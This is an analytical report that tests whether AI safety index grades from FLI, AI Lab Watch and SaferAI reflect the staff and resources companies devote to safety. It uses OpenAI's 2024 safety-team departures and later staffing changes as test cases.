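# Do AI safety index grades track what companies put into safety? Testing resourcing grades against independent evidence

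## What do AI safety indices grade, and what would validating a grade mean?

An AI safety index is a published scorecard in which outsiders grade AI developers on their safety practices. Most of the graded companies are frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models. The practices range from testing a model for dangerous abilities before release to protecting employees who report problems. The evidence behind the grades can run to a hundred pages, which few people read, so most readers take away only the letter or percentage.

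Many people who look up a company's grade want to know how seriously it takes safety, and one obvious sign is the resources it puts into safety. In this report, a company's "allocation" means the staff, computing power ("compute") and money it devotes to safety work, counted either as an amount or as a share of its total. A reasonable guess is that companies with larger allocations get higher grades, because a company with a big safety team should publish more safety research, test its models harder and write better plans. Checking that guess has to start with how the graders arrive at the grades.

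### From evidence to letter grade in the FLI index

The main scorecard is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. FLI released the first edition on 11 December 2024 (United Nations University, *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test*). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, got the highest grade, a C. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, and Elon Musk's company xAI got a D-. FLI released a second edition in July 2025 and a third on 2 December 2025, the date on the press release (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The fourth and latest edition came out in July 2026.

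All four have six domains, whose names vary slightly: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. The grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) already use these domains, and later editions kept them so that readers could compare companies over time.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) starts by choosing indicators, which are single items of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* has 37 indicators, with ten in the Information Sharing domain and only four in Existential Safety. FLI's staff then gather evidence on each company for each indicator, which for this edition they did until 3 June 2026. Most of the material is public: model documentation, research papers, policies,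 interviews with executives, and investigative journalism. To fill gaps, FLI also emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. The Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and xAI did not.

All this goes into grading sheets, one for each domain. Each sheet explains what its indicators cover and why FLI thinks they matter, then presents the evidence company by company. A reviewer gives each company a letter grade from A+ to F at the end of the sheet.

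Reviewers give each company a single letter grade for a whole domain, and may add a comment, but they do not grade individual indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says that seven reviewers "assigned grades across 37 indicators," which could be misread as 37 grades for each company.

The seven reviewers in July 2026 were machine learning professors and governance specialists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Each graded only the domains close to their expertise. FLI converts the letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7 and an F is 0. It averages these numbers across reviewers to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade.

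Anthropic's domain grades in July 2026 were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Converted to numbers, these average 2.55, but the published overall score is 2.66, presumably because FLI calculates it from the unrounded domain averages. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 cut-off for a C+, and the same report lists it as a C in the score table and a C+ in the running text.

FLI sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. One reviewer may base a grade almost entirely on a company's published plan and give its research output little weight, while another may do the opposite. FLI wanted its experts to use their judgment, and it concedes that this freedom is in tension with consistency across the panel. As a result, nobody outside the panel can tell how much a given indicator contributed to a grade.

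Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so we can't tell from a published grade how much the reviewers agreed. Suppose three reviewers grade a company on Existential Safety. If all three give it a D+, the average is 1.3 and the company gets a D+. If they give it a B, a D and an F, the average is 1.33 and the company still gets a D+. We also don't know how many reviewers' grades went into each average. The December 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had eight reviewers and eight companies, required grades from at least three reviewers for a domain score. FLI's account of the July 2026 procedure has no such minimum.

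### Where resources enter

FLI gives no separate grade for resourcing, meaning the staff, compute or money a company puts into safety. This report uses the Existential Safety domain grade as FLI's resourcing grade because it comes closest. That grade concerns how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It is based on four indicators, which determine how closely it measures resourcing.

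One indicator, strategy, covers whether the company has published a detailed plan for keeping very advanced systems under control. Another, internal monitoring, covers whether the company watches for misbehavior by its own models while employees use them in-house. Neither is about resources, though both take resources to do well. FLI's explanation of the strategy indicator mentions "resources" among the things that should back a good plan. The sheet has columns for the strategy and for a quantitative safety plan, but none for resources.

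The remaining two come closer. "Technical AI Safety Research" counts each company's publications on subjects relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. In the July 2026 sheet, the totals run from 46 for Anthropic to none for four of the nine companies. FLI includes the count because company safety research "reflects a meaningful investment in understanding and mitigating these risks," which is close to a claim about allocation. That may be true, but papers are a safety team's output, and the number of papers per researcher varies with how much a company lets its researchers publish. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled the list that FLI's count builds on, once remarked that Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish "surprisingly little given how many safety researchers they employ."

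The last indicator is support for safety researchers outside the company, through mentoring, grants and access to models. Here the sheet does include dollar amounts. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, and a $7.5 million commitment by OpenAI to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. Anthropic and OpenAI each offer outside researchers credits for using their models, typically about $1,000 or up to that amount. These sums are probably a small part of what a company spends on safety, and we can infer little about the rest from them.

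The scale given to reviewers describes an A in Existential Safety as a comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards and research plans. A C is a basic strategy with limited technical safeguards, and an F is no credible strategy, or conduct that increases the risk. None of the five descriptions mentions staff, compute or budgets. A reviewer who applied the scale strictly would therefore grade a company with five safety researchers and an excellent published plan well above one with five hundred safety researchers and no published plan.

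The reviewers do not seem to have applied it so strictly. According to FLI's summary of their comments, they found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy." These companies scored above the rest in July 2026 only because they had a more substantial record of research and of support for outside researchers. Such a record takes people and money to produce, which is the best reason for treating the grade as a resourcing grade.

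The published Existential Safety grades vary little. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Meta named a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team in its survey answers, while FLI found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Both got an F, so the grades can't show whether Meta allocates more to safety than xAI does.

Staffing also affected grades in the Safety Frameworks domain, which covers companies' written policies on which risks they track and what they promise to do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no such policy. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and FLI reports that reviewers gave these two "a small raise" for having dedicated safety teams. So at least one reviewer counted staff toward a grade whose scale doesn't mention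 them, and an analyst who looked only at Existential Safety would miss this.

None of this affects the overall grade much. Each domain makes up a sixth of it, so raising a company's Existential Safety grade from a D to a C would add only 0.17 to its overall score, roughly half the gap between neighboring grades. If a reviewer weighed the domain's four indicators equally, the research count would make up about 4 percent of the overall grade. The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to how companies allocate resources.

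### The survey question about safety staff

FLI has tried to measure staffing directly. In its survey, it asks any company with teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research" to name each team, describe its mission, and give an approximate number of technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time staff as one. The company should separate immediate product safety, such as filters that block harmful requests, from forward-looking research. It should also assign each person to one primary team to prevent double counting.

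If all nine companies had answered the question in full, we would have a table of safety headcounts on a roughly common definition. The July 2026 answers were as follows.

| Company | Teams named in the answer | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | A "Safety Center" for immediate product safety | "10+" |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
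| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | No number |
| Google DeepMind | Column appears blank | No number |

The other four companies did not return the survey. Only one of the nine companies gave a number, Z.ai's "10+", which has no upper limit. Z.ai also described its Safety Center as doing work such as jailbreak prevention (stopping users from talking a model out of its rules) and safety classifiers, which is the product safety work that FLI wanted companies to keep separate from research. Google DeepMind's blank is harder to interpret than a missing survey would be, because the company answered other questions in the same part of the form.

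We don't know why the larger companies left the number out. They may regard it as commercially sensitive, or they may find it hard to decide who counts as doing safety work. Some definitions would include a researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, while others would treat that as ordinary product work.

FLI gave its reviewers the survey results along with the grading sheets. While grading, they could see that OpenAI had listed eight subteams and projects and that Z.ai had listed one center, but not how many people worked in OpenAI's eight. A long list of team names may well have impressed some reviewers, but there is no way to find out because individual grades are confidential.

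FLI acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it says it cannot assess spending on cybersecurity to protect models from theft, because companies rarely publish it. FLI also cannot verify what companies do report, so it has to take official statements as truthful. A company could therefore double its safety staff without telling anyone and get the same grade, or raise its grade by writing up a plan it already had.

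### AI Lab Watch and SaferAI

The other scorecard that bears on resourcing is AI Lab Watch (2025), a website written by one person, Stein-Perlman. It scores seven companies in percentages across seven categories. According to FLI, he last updated it in September 2025. Each category has a fixed, published weight, from 27 percent for risk assessment down to 6 percent for planning. This is an advantage over FLI's scorecard because readers can see how much each category contributed to a company's total.

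Its resourcing grade is the category "Boosting safety research," which has a weight of 14 percent. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 68 percent there, Google DeepMind 56, OpenAI 37, Meta 28, Microsoft 15, DeepSeek 8 and xAI zero. Scores are spread much more widely than in FLI's Existential Safety domain. The category also matters more to the totals than its weight suggests, because scores in the other categories are low. It supplies about 9.5 of the 27 percentage points in Anthropic's total and nearly 4 of the 5 in Meta's.

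But the category covers a little less than its name suggests. In Stein-Perlman's description, companies should do safety research focused on extreme risks, publish it so that other developers benefit, and help outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to models. The description doesn't include the size of a safety team or its budget. A company that employed many safety researchers but kept their findings to itself would score badly by design, because the category is about helping the field.

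Stein-Perlman endorses "the words more than the numbers" in his scorecard, and calls both the scores on particular criteria and the weights "largely judgment calls." In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the rebuilt scorecard, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers but thought they were much better than nothing. One reader replied by asking what a score of 100 percent, or 50, or 37, would mean. Anyone who wants to compare the percentages with headcounts has to address this question. If 68 percent has no fixed meaning, the comparison can still test whether the companies are ranked in the right order, but it can hardly test whether Anthropic does "twice as well" as OpenAI.

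The two scorecards are also not independent of each other. FLI takes Stein-Perlman's list of papers, which runs to July 2025, and extends it to later months and more companies. If the two resourcing grades agree, part of the reason is that both are based on that list.

A third organization, the nonprofit SaferAI, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish, and FLI has borrowed its criteria for the Safety Frameworks domain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, with totals from 34 percent for Anthropic down to 8 percent for Cohere. A few of the criteria concern resources, but only slightly. The July 2025 list in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) includes the item "executive risk officer with sufficient resources," on which Anthropic scored 75 percent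 and the other four companies scored zero. Under SaferAI's nested weights, this item makes up less than 1 percent of a company's total.

The companion list, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), mentions resources and time for open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. The item for a company's own testers is worth about 2.5 percent of the total, and all five companies scored zero on it. A similar item covers external testers.

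These items concern what a company has written down. Stelling and colleagues score frameworks at face value, and they warn that a company with strong internal practices and thin documents may score too low, while one with strong promises and poor follow-through may score too high. A promise that the risk officer will have sufficient resources is worth having, but it is not a budget. SaferAI's ratings therefore contain no useful resourcing grade. They also show how far "safety" scores can diverge when raters look at different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch in July 2025 gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 21.

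### What it would take to validate a grade

Validating a grade means showing that it measures what its users think it measures. The most direct way is to compare it with an independent measure of the same thing. Psychologists who study tests call the independent measure a criterion. A score has criterion validity to the degree that it agrees with the criterion or predicts it. For example, if companies with higher Existential Safety grades also employed more safety researchers, the grade would have some criterion validity for safety staffing.

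A grade that is valid for one purpose may be useless for another. FLI never set out to measure headcount, so even if its grades were unrelated to headcount, they might still summarize well what companies have published and promised. The mistake would be made by people who read the grades as evidence of how companies allocate resources, though FLI somewhat encourages that reading with its remark about "meaningful investment."

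The comparison is worth little if the graders have already seen the criterion, a fault called criterion contamination. Paper counts are the clearest example. Suppose someone reports that FLI's Existential Safety grades agree well with the number of safety papers each company publishes. The reviewers had those counts in the grading sheet when they chose their letters, so we should expect agreement, and it would not be independent evidence that the grades are valid. A clean criterion has to come from a source the graders did not use, which is hard to find because FLI's staff search almost everything public.

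A grade also needs reliability, the degree to which a measure gives the same result when it is repeated or when someone else makes it. If a second panel of seven experts read FLI's July 2026 sheets and gave OpenAI an F in Existential Safety where the first gave a D+, the grade would depend on who sat on the panel as well as on what OpenAI did. A grade that varies like this cannot track allocation closely, however good the reviewers are. FLI could estimate the variation from the individual reviewers' grades it holds, but outsiders cannot. AI Lab Watch has a single scorer, so there is no second set of scores to compare. At SaferAI, additional researchers reviewed the first scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. This probably improved the scores, but the totals don't show how much the scorers initially disagreed.

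Even a simple headcount can be an ambiguous criterion. Suppose one company has 100 safety researchers among 1,000 technical staff, and another has 150 among 5,000. The second has more safety researchers, but they make up only 3 percent of its technical staff, compared with 10 percent at the first. Which company should get the better resourcing grade depends on the purpose of the grade. The amount matters more if the worry is whether enough people in the world are working on a hard technical problem, while the share is more useful for judging a company's priorities. None of the three scorecards defines its grade in terms of either measure, so a grade could agree with one and contradict the other. In its survey, FLI asks companies for the number of technical safety staff but not the total number of technical staff, so even complete answers would not have been enough to calculate shares without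 company totals from elsewhere.

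## Did the grades register the 2024 departures from OpenAI's safety teams?

A grade that measures how much a company puts into safety should fall when the company loses a large part of its safety staff. This happened to OpenAI in 2024, and journalists and former employees described the departures in unusual detail. A clean test of the resourcing grades would need scores from before and after the departures, on the same scale, from graders who had not read news coverage of them, and no such scores exist. In the most direct of the partial comparisons available, OpenAI's score held up slightly better than those of its two closest rivals.

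### Who left, and how many

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and pledged it a fifth of the compute the company then had. Safety-focused staff began leaving in early 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 grading sheets. William Saunders, an interpretability engineer, resigned in February. In April, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher. He says he was fired for sending board members a memo about security gaps, while OpenAI says he leaked confidential information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned the same month because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

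The team's two leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in mid-May. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products." On 17 May, CNBC reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team (Field, 2024, *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks*). On 21 May, Fortune (2024) covered the resignations and the accusations that OpenAI was putting product launches ahead of safety.

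After disbanding the Superalignment team, OpenAI moved the remaining staff into its broader research efforts, according to a 28 May report in Fortune (2024). The same day, the company announced a new Safety and Security Committee that would make recommendations to its board after 90 days. OpenAI's allocation to safety fell by less than the headlines implied if the reassigned researchers continued the same work, but by more than the resignations alone would show if their new managers moved them to product work.

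In August 2024, Fortune reported that 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety researchers had left that year. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The departures amounted to about 47 percent of the group, but the figure doesn't count new hires, so the net loss may have been smaller. Fortune also quoted a former employee who thought people were giving up as the company turned toward products.

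Miles Brundage, head of the AGI Readiness team, also left in October, and OpenAI disbanded that team too. Richard Ngo, who had reported to Brundage, and Rosie Campbell, another team member, left as well. AGI Readiness worked on policy questions, such as whether the company and the outside world were prepared for AGI. Adding its members to Fortune's 14 would therefore mix policy staff with technical researchers, and only the technical researchers fit the definition FLI uses when it asks companies about safety teams.

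Sources also disagree about when people left. On 15 May Fortune (2024) reproduced a post in which Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said Saunders and Kokotajlo had left within "the last week or so." By FLI's dating, Saunders had been gone for about three months and Kokotajlo since April. An analyst who built a monthly headcount from news stories could easily make errors of this size.

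OpenAI could have settled the numbers by answering the survey that FLI sent to companies in 2024, which asked for the name and size of each safety team, in full-time equivalent technical staff, and for the rough percentage of technical staff who worked on one. OpenAI declined to take part. It answered FLI's next survey, in 2025, but on safety teams it said only that it had "multiple teams across safety research," while xAI reported four people. By then FLI had dropped the question about percentages. OpenAI therefore gave FLI no figure in either year, and neither confirmed nor disputed Fortune's figure in its answers.

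### The missing baseline

FLI published its first index almost seven months after Superalignment ended. It had started gathering evidence for the index on 14 May, three days before Field's report. FLI therefore never graded OpenAI while the team was intact, and nobody can say whether the panel would have given the company a higher grade then.

AI Lab Watch launched closer to the event, on 30 April 2024, 17 days before the news of the team's dissolution (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*). One reader remarked at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic scored as the least bad of the companies. Archived copies from early May and from later that summer could still show whether Stein-Perlman lowered OpenAI's scores after the dissolution, but there are several reasons to expect little from the comparison.

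The scorecard was in beta at its launch, and Stein-Perlman was asking readers to point out mistakes, so a change in OpenAI's score that summer could have been a correction. The launch score may also have included no points for the Superalignment compute pledge, which would have left none to remove when the team closed. When another reader complained that the scores did not reflect the pledge, Stein-Perlman answered that it was smaller than people thought, a point he also made elsewhere that spring. He was following events closely and wrote about the team's denied requests for compute and OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, so a lower score would have shown only that he knew about these events.

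The current scorecard can't show whether OpenAI's grades changed after the departures. Stein-Perlman wrote in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* that he had redone the content from scratch when he replaced the old one, so there is no spring 2024 score to compare with OpenAI's 37 percent for boosting safety research in July 2025. The planning category has no comparable earlier score either. AI Lab Watch gave OpenAI zero for planning in July 2025, Anthropic 14 percent and Google DeepMind 26. OpenAI's zero may not be a result of losing the team that was supposed to plan for superintelligence, since Stein-Perlman might have given it a zero on the same criteria in April 2024.

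### What the reviewers knew in December 2024

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its first panel grading sheets that described the departures in three places (*FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, 2024). In the Existential Safety sheet, a note beside OpenAI's Superalignment strategy said that the company had abandoned the team after its leaders left. The same sheet's entry on safety research included Fortune's figure of 14 departures out of 30 staff, the former employee's remark and the end of the AGI Readiness team. The Governance sheet also covered the end of the Superalignment team, as part of whether OpenAI had kept its public commitments.

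This is a clear case of criterion contamination, because the reviewers had been told about the staff loss that Fortune reported. Fortune's figure therefore could not have independently confirmed the December grade, even if that grade had been very low. At most, the grades can show how much weight the reviewers gave to the loss.

Reviewers seem to have given the departures only moderate weight. OpenAI scored 0.93 in Existential Safety, a D-, against 1.10 for Google DeepMind and 1.57 for Anthropic. The research entry also included a staff figure for Google DeepMind, whose existential risk team had reported having 30 to 50 people. If OpenAI had 16 AGI safety researchers left, its group was about a third to a half the size of Google DeepMind's. Yet the two companies' scores were only 0.17 apart, about half the distance between neighboring grades. The two headcounts come from different sources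 and may not cover the same kind of work, but a reviewer who cared mainly about staff numbers would probably have separated the companies by more.

FLI's summary of the reviewers' comments supports this reading. On Existential Safety, the reviewers named OpenAI as one of only three companies seriously researching how humans can stay in control. They criticized the content of its work, finding its published principles reasonable but not a plan, and its research on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check) underdeveloped. The summary mentions the "disbandment of safety teams" only under Governance, next to OpenAI's planned change to a for-profit structure.

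### From December 2024 to July 2025

The second edition came out seven months after the first, and this time the reviewers' comments on Existential Safety addressed staffing directly. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI had become less focused on safety over the past year and had "lost most of its researchers in this area." "Most" is slightly more than Fortune's 47 percent, so the reviewer may have included later departures or rounded up. The Future of Life Institute reported that the panel saw high turnover on the safety team as a sign of shifting priorities. It advised the company to "Rebuild lost safety team capacity," but listed this among improvements it thought companies could make "with relatively modest effort."

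FLI also attributed the fall in OpenAI's grade, from a D- to an F, to the company's deteriorating safety culture. The letter grades make this plausible, but the exact scores, which FLI published in both editions, show a different pattern. All three leading companies dropped by one letter step. Because a D- is worth 0.7 points and an F is worth zero, OpenAI appears from the letter grades to have lost 0.7 points, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to have lost 0.3 each.

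| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.57 (D+) | 1.00 (D) | -0.57 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.10 (D) | 0.77 (D-) | -0.33 |
| OpenAI | 0.93 (D-) | 0.67 (F) | -0.26 |
| xAI | 0.35 (F) | 0.23 (F) | -0.12 |
| Meta | 0.17 (F) | 0.33 (F) | +0.16 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 0 (F) | 0 (F) | 0 |

OpenAI's score fell the least of the three. Anthropic's fell more than twice as far, although a reviewer praised its "world-leading research" on models that scheme or only pretend to be aligned. OpenAI got the F because FLI rounds down to the nearest letter grade, and its 0.67 was just below the 0.7 needed for a D-.

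The July scores also suggest how many reviewers gave them. Reviewers can only give grades worth 0, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and so on, which limits the averages that a panel of a given size can produce. The scores of 1.00, 0.77, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.23 fit a panel of three or six, but not four or five. FLI had six reviewers in total and says that not all of them graded every domain, so three is more likely. With either panel size, if one reviewer had graded OpenAI a single step higher, its average would have been above 0.7 and it would have kept its D- instead of falling to the F that FLI presented as a verdict on its safety culture.

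OpenAI's score was already low, so it had fewer points to lose. Anthropic lost 36 percent of its December score, Google DeepMind 30 percent and OpenAI 28 percent. The three declines are similar by this measure, and OpenAI still shows no extra loss.

The grades may have reflected the departures even though they fell by similar amounts at all three companies. The 14 researchers Fortune reported on had left OpenAI, and both teams had closed, before the first panel graded the company in December. If that panel had already lowered OpenAI's grade because of the departures, the second panel had no reason to lower it again, and we should expect roughly similar declines. But without an earlier grade, we can't tell how much the departures affected the December score.

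By July 2025 FLI had also moved most of the evidence. The entry on safety research now consisted of paper counts, which for OpenAI were higher in 2024 than in 2023. The Existential Safety sheet still noted the end of Superalignment, but it also listed that team's $10 million grant program from 2023 as support for outside researchers. The departures of Saunders, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Leike, Sutskever, Brundage and Campbell were now in the Governance sheet, under an indicator on whether employees feel able to raise concerns. For that indicator, FLI wrote that evidence from the past 24 months should count twice as much as older evidence, and all of these departures fell within that period. OpenAI's Governance score still rose from 1.43 to 1.70. The same sheets showed that OpenAI was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers gave it credit for that.

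### OpenAI's overall score went up

OpenAI's overall score rose from 1.32 (D+) to 2.10 (C), and it overtook Google DeepMind for second place. A reader who looked only at overall grades would have concluded that OpenAI had become much safer.

| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.10 | 2.20 | +0.10 |
| Current Harms | 1.68 | 3.00 | +1.32 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.90 | 2.00 | +1.10 |
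| Existential Safety | 0.93 | 0.67 | -0.26 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.43 | 1.70 | +0.27 |
| Information Sharing | 0.88 | 3.00 | +2.12 |
| Overall | 1.32 | 2.10 | +0.78 |

Nearly all of the rise came from three domains: Information Sharing, Current Harms and Safety Frameworks. These cover what the company discloses, how its models perform on safety tests and what it commits to in its written policy. A company can improve on all of these while its long-term safety research shrinks. If every reviewer had given OpenAI a zero for Existential Safety in July 2025, its overall score would still have been 1.98, far above its 1.32 in December 2024.

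### Other reasons the scores could have moved

The review panel was one of several things besides the companies that changed between the two editions. Yoshua Bengio stepped back for lack of time, Atoosa Kasirzadeh paused her work because of a family emergency, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined, which left six reviewers instead of seven. At least four people graded each domain in December, so if only three graded Existential Safety in July, the group for that domain changed more than the list of names suggests. A stricter group would lower every company's score, and the scores of all three leaders fell.

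The wording of the grading scale also changed, and this may have mattered more. In December 2024, a D in Existential Safety meant that a company had a strategy that might work to mitigate some large risks from superintelligent AI. An F meant that it had no strategy, or one that the reviewer assessed as useless. In July 2025, a D required a strategy that "may prevent catastrophic risks," and an F covered any strategy unlikely to prevent them. A company whose research might reduce some dangers but probably would not prevent a catastrophe could therefore have dropped from a D to an F without changing anything it did. Judging by the reviewers' comments, all three leading companies fit this description fairly well.

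Existential Safety had four indicators in both editions, so FLI's overall cut from 42 indicators to 33 explains less than it seems to. Within Existential Safety, FLI replaced an indicator describing each company's ambitions for powerful AI with one on whether companies monitor their own models during internal use. FLI found no such safeguards in place at any of the seven companies in the July edition. Google DeepMind had published an early sketch of a plan, and the entries for the other six were weaker. Adding an indicator on which every company does badly would tend to lower every company's score.

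How FLI cut and regrouped the indicators matters more for the overall score. In December 2024 the domain now called Information Sharing included lobbying, and reviewers criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing safety regulation. FLI later moved lobbying to Governance and added indicators on which OpenAI did well, such as publishing a detailed specification of how its models should behave.

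The remaining possible explanation for the rise in OpenAI's overall score is that it answered FLI's second survey after refusing the first. FLI penalized the refusal in the Information Sharing domain (then called Transparency and Communication). It described the penalty as one grade step in its methodology, which would be about 0.3, and as "one grade point" in its instructions to reviewers, which would be 1.0. Removing even the larger penalty would explain only 0.17 of the 0.78 rise. OpenAI also got credit for answering the second survey, but that can't have been decisive, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't answer it and still gained 2.07 and 1.87 points in the domain, nearly as much as OpenAI's 2.12. In Existential Safety, the survey could have helped OpenAI only by giving reviewers new information. OpenAI told FLI that it had an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, and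 pointed to a public page of principles that was already in the grading sheet.

The panel, the scale and the monitoring indicator would have affected all the companies, so comparing OpenAI with its rivals should remove much of their influence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind lost 0.45 points on average in Existential Safety, and OpenAI lost 0.26. If the grade had responded to the departures between the two editions, OpenAI should have lost more than the others, but it lost 0.19 less. This is weak evidence, though, because with three reviewers, one person changing a grade by a full letter moves the average by 0.33. The whole difference could come from one reviewer who thought slightly better of OpenAI, or slightly worse of Anthropic, than the reviewer they replaced.

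## Did the grades follow staffing changes after 2024?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not graded any company when OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024, so there is no earlier grade to compare with later ones. It had graded both OpenAI and xAI by early 2026, when OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and xAI reportedly lost safety staff. Both changes came between the evidence cutoffs for FLI's December 2025 edition (8 November 2025) and its July 2026 edition (3 June 2026).

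The two editions are also fairly comparable. Existential Safety had the same four indicators in both, and six reviewers sat on both panels. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left after the December edition, and Robert Trager joined for the July one.

| Company | Existential Safety, Dec 2025 | Existential Safety, July 2026 | Overall score, Dec 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Change in overall score |
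|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D+ | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | D | D+ | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | D | D | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| Meta | F | F | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | F | F | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | F | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| xAI | F | F | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |

FLI's summary tables for these editions give exact scores for the overall grade but only letters for the domains. Since FLI rounds down, a D covers scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3, and a D+ covers 1.3 to just under 1.7. OpenAI's rise from D to D+ could therefore be anywhere from 0.01 to almost 0.7 points.

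OpenAI's resourcing grade rose in the period when it closed a team with "alignment" in its name. Its overall grade fell from C+ to C, but the underlying score dropped by only 0.03, just enough to cross the 2.3 boundary.

### OpenAI's Mission Alignment team

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the closure in February 2026. OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, had become the company's "chief futurist."

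OpenAI created this team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, quotes OpenAI's description of the team as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission." That work differs from "alignment" in the usual AI safety sense, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend.

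Some coverage confused this team with OpenAI's alignment researchers. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* called Achiam the former head of the "Alignment team" and quoted a job posting for that team. The Alignment team does technical research, and OpenAI still listed it in its answers to FLI's survey that spring. The website Ftrain quotes a different opening of the same story, about a team designed "to communicate the company's mission to the public and to its own employees," so TechCrunch probably reworded the article after publishing it. An analyst who logged staffing events from headlines could easily have recorded the disbanding as the loss of an alignment research team.

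OpenAI described the closure as a routine reorganization and said the team's members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company, though it did not say where. The closure was a much smaller event than the departures Fortune reported in 2024. The seven employees in Platformer's report all stayed at OpenAI, and most probably never fit FLI's definition of technical safety staff.

The closure therefore gave reviewers little reason to lower the grade, and a grade that measured allocation accurately should have barely changed. The rise to a D+ is no evidence that the grade is inaccurate, but it is not much evidence that the grade is accurate either, because the closure would not have affected a grade that ignored staffing.

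### What FLI told its reviewers

Neither the Existential Safety sheet nor the Governance sheet for July 2026 mentions the closure. Reviewers may have read about it in the news, but FLI did not tell them about it. This makes the closure a cleaner test than the 2024 departures, which FLI had described to its first panel, but the closure was too small to matter.

The Existential Safety sheet did include OpenAI's pledge to the Alignment Project, made in the same month as the news of the closure. It also described a new system in which an AI model reads the full record of what OpenAI's internal coding agents do and alerts the company to suspicious actions. A reviewer who relied on the sheet would have concluded that OpenAI added to its safety work in early 2026.

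These additions may explain the D+, but the Future of Life Institute gives no reason for it. Anthropic also rose to a D+, even though the sheet noted that it had dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. According to the report's key findings, no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. The statement is true but oddly worded, and it may come from an earlier stage of the calculation. A one-step rise shouldn't carry much weight.

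The link between the sheet and the reviewers' comments is clearer in the Governance domain. Its indicator on raising safety concerns also covers departures linked to safety governance. For OpenAI, the sheet described the January firing of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave a different reason for the firing. FLI's summary of the reviewers' comments cites this case by name, and OpenAI's Governance grade fell from C+ to C.

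In their comments, reviewers mentioned the firing, which FLI had listed, but not the team closure, which it had left out. With only two cases this could be a coincidence, but we would expect it if reviewers work mainly from the sheets. If they do, whether a staffing change affects a grade depends first on whether FLI's researchers include it.

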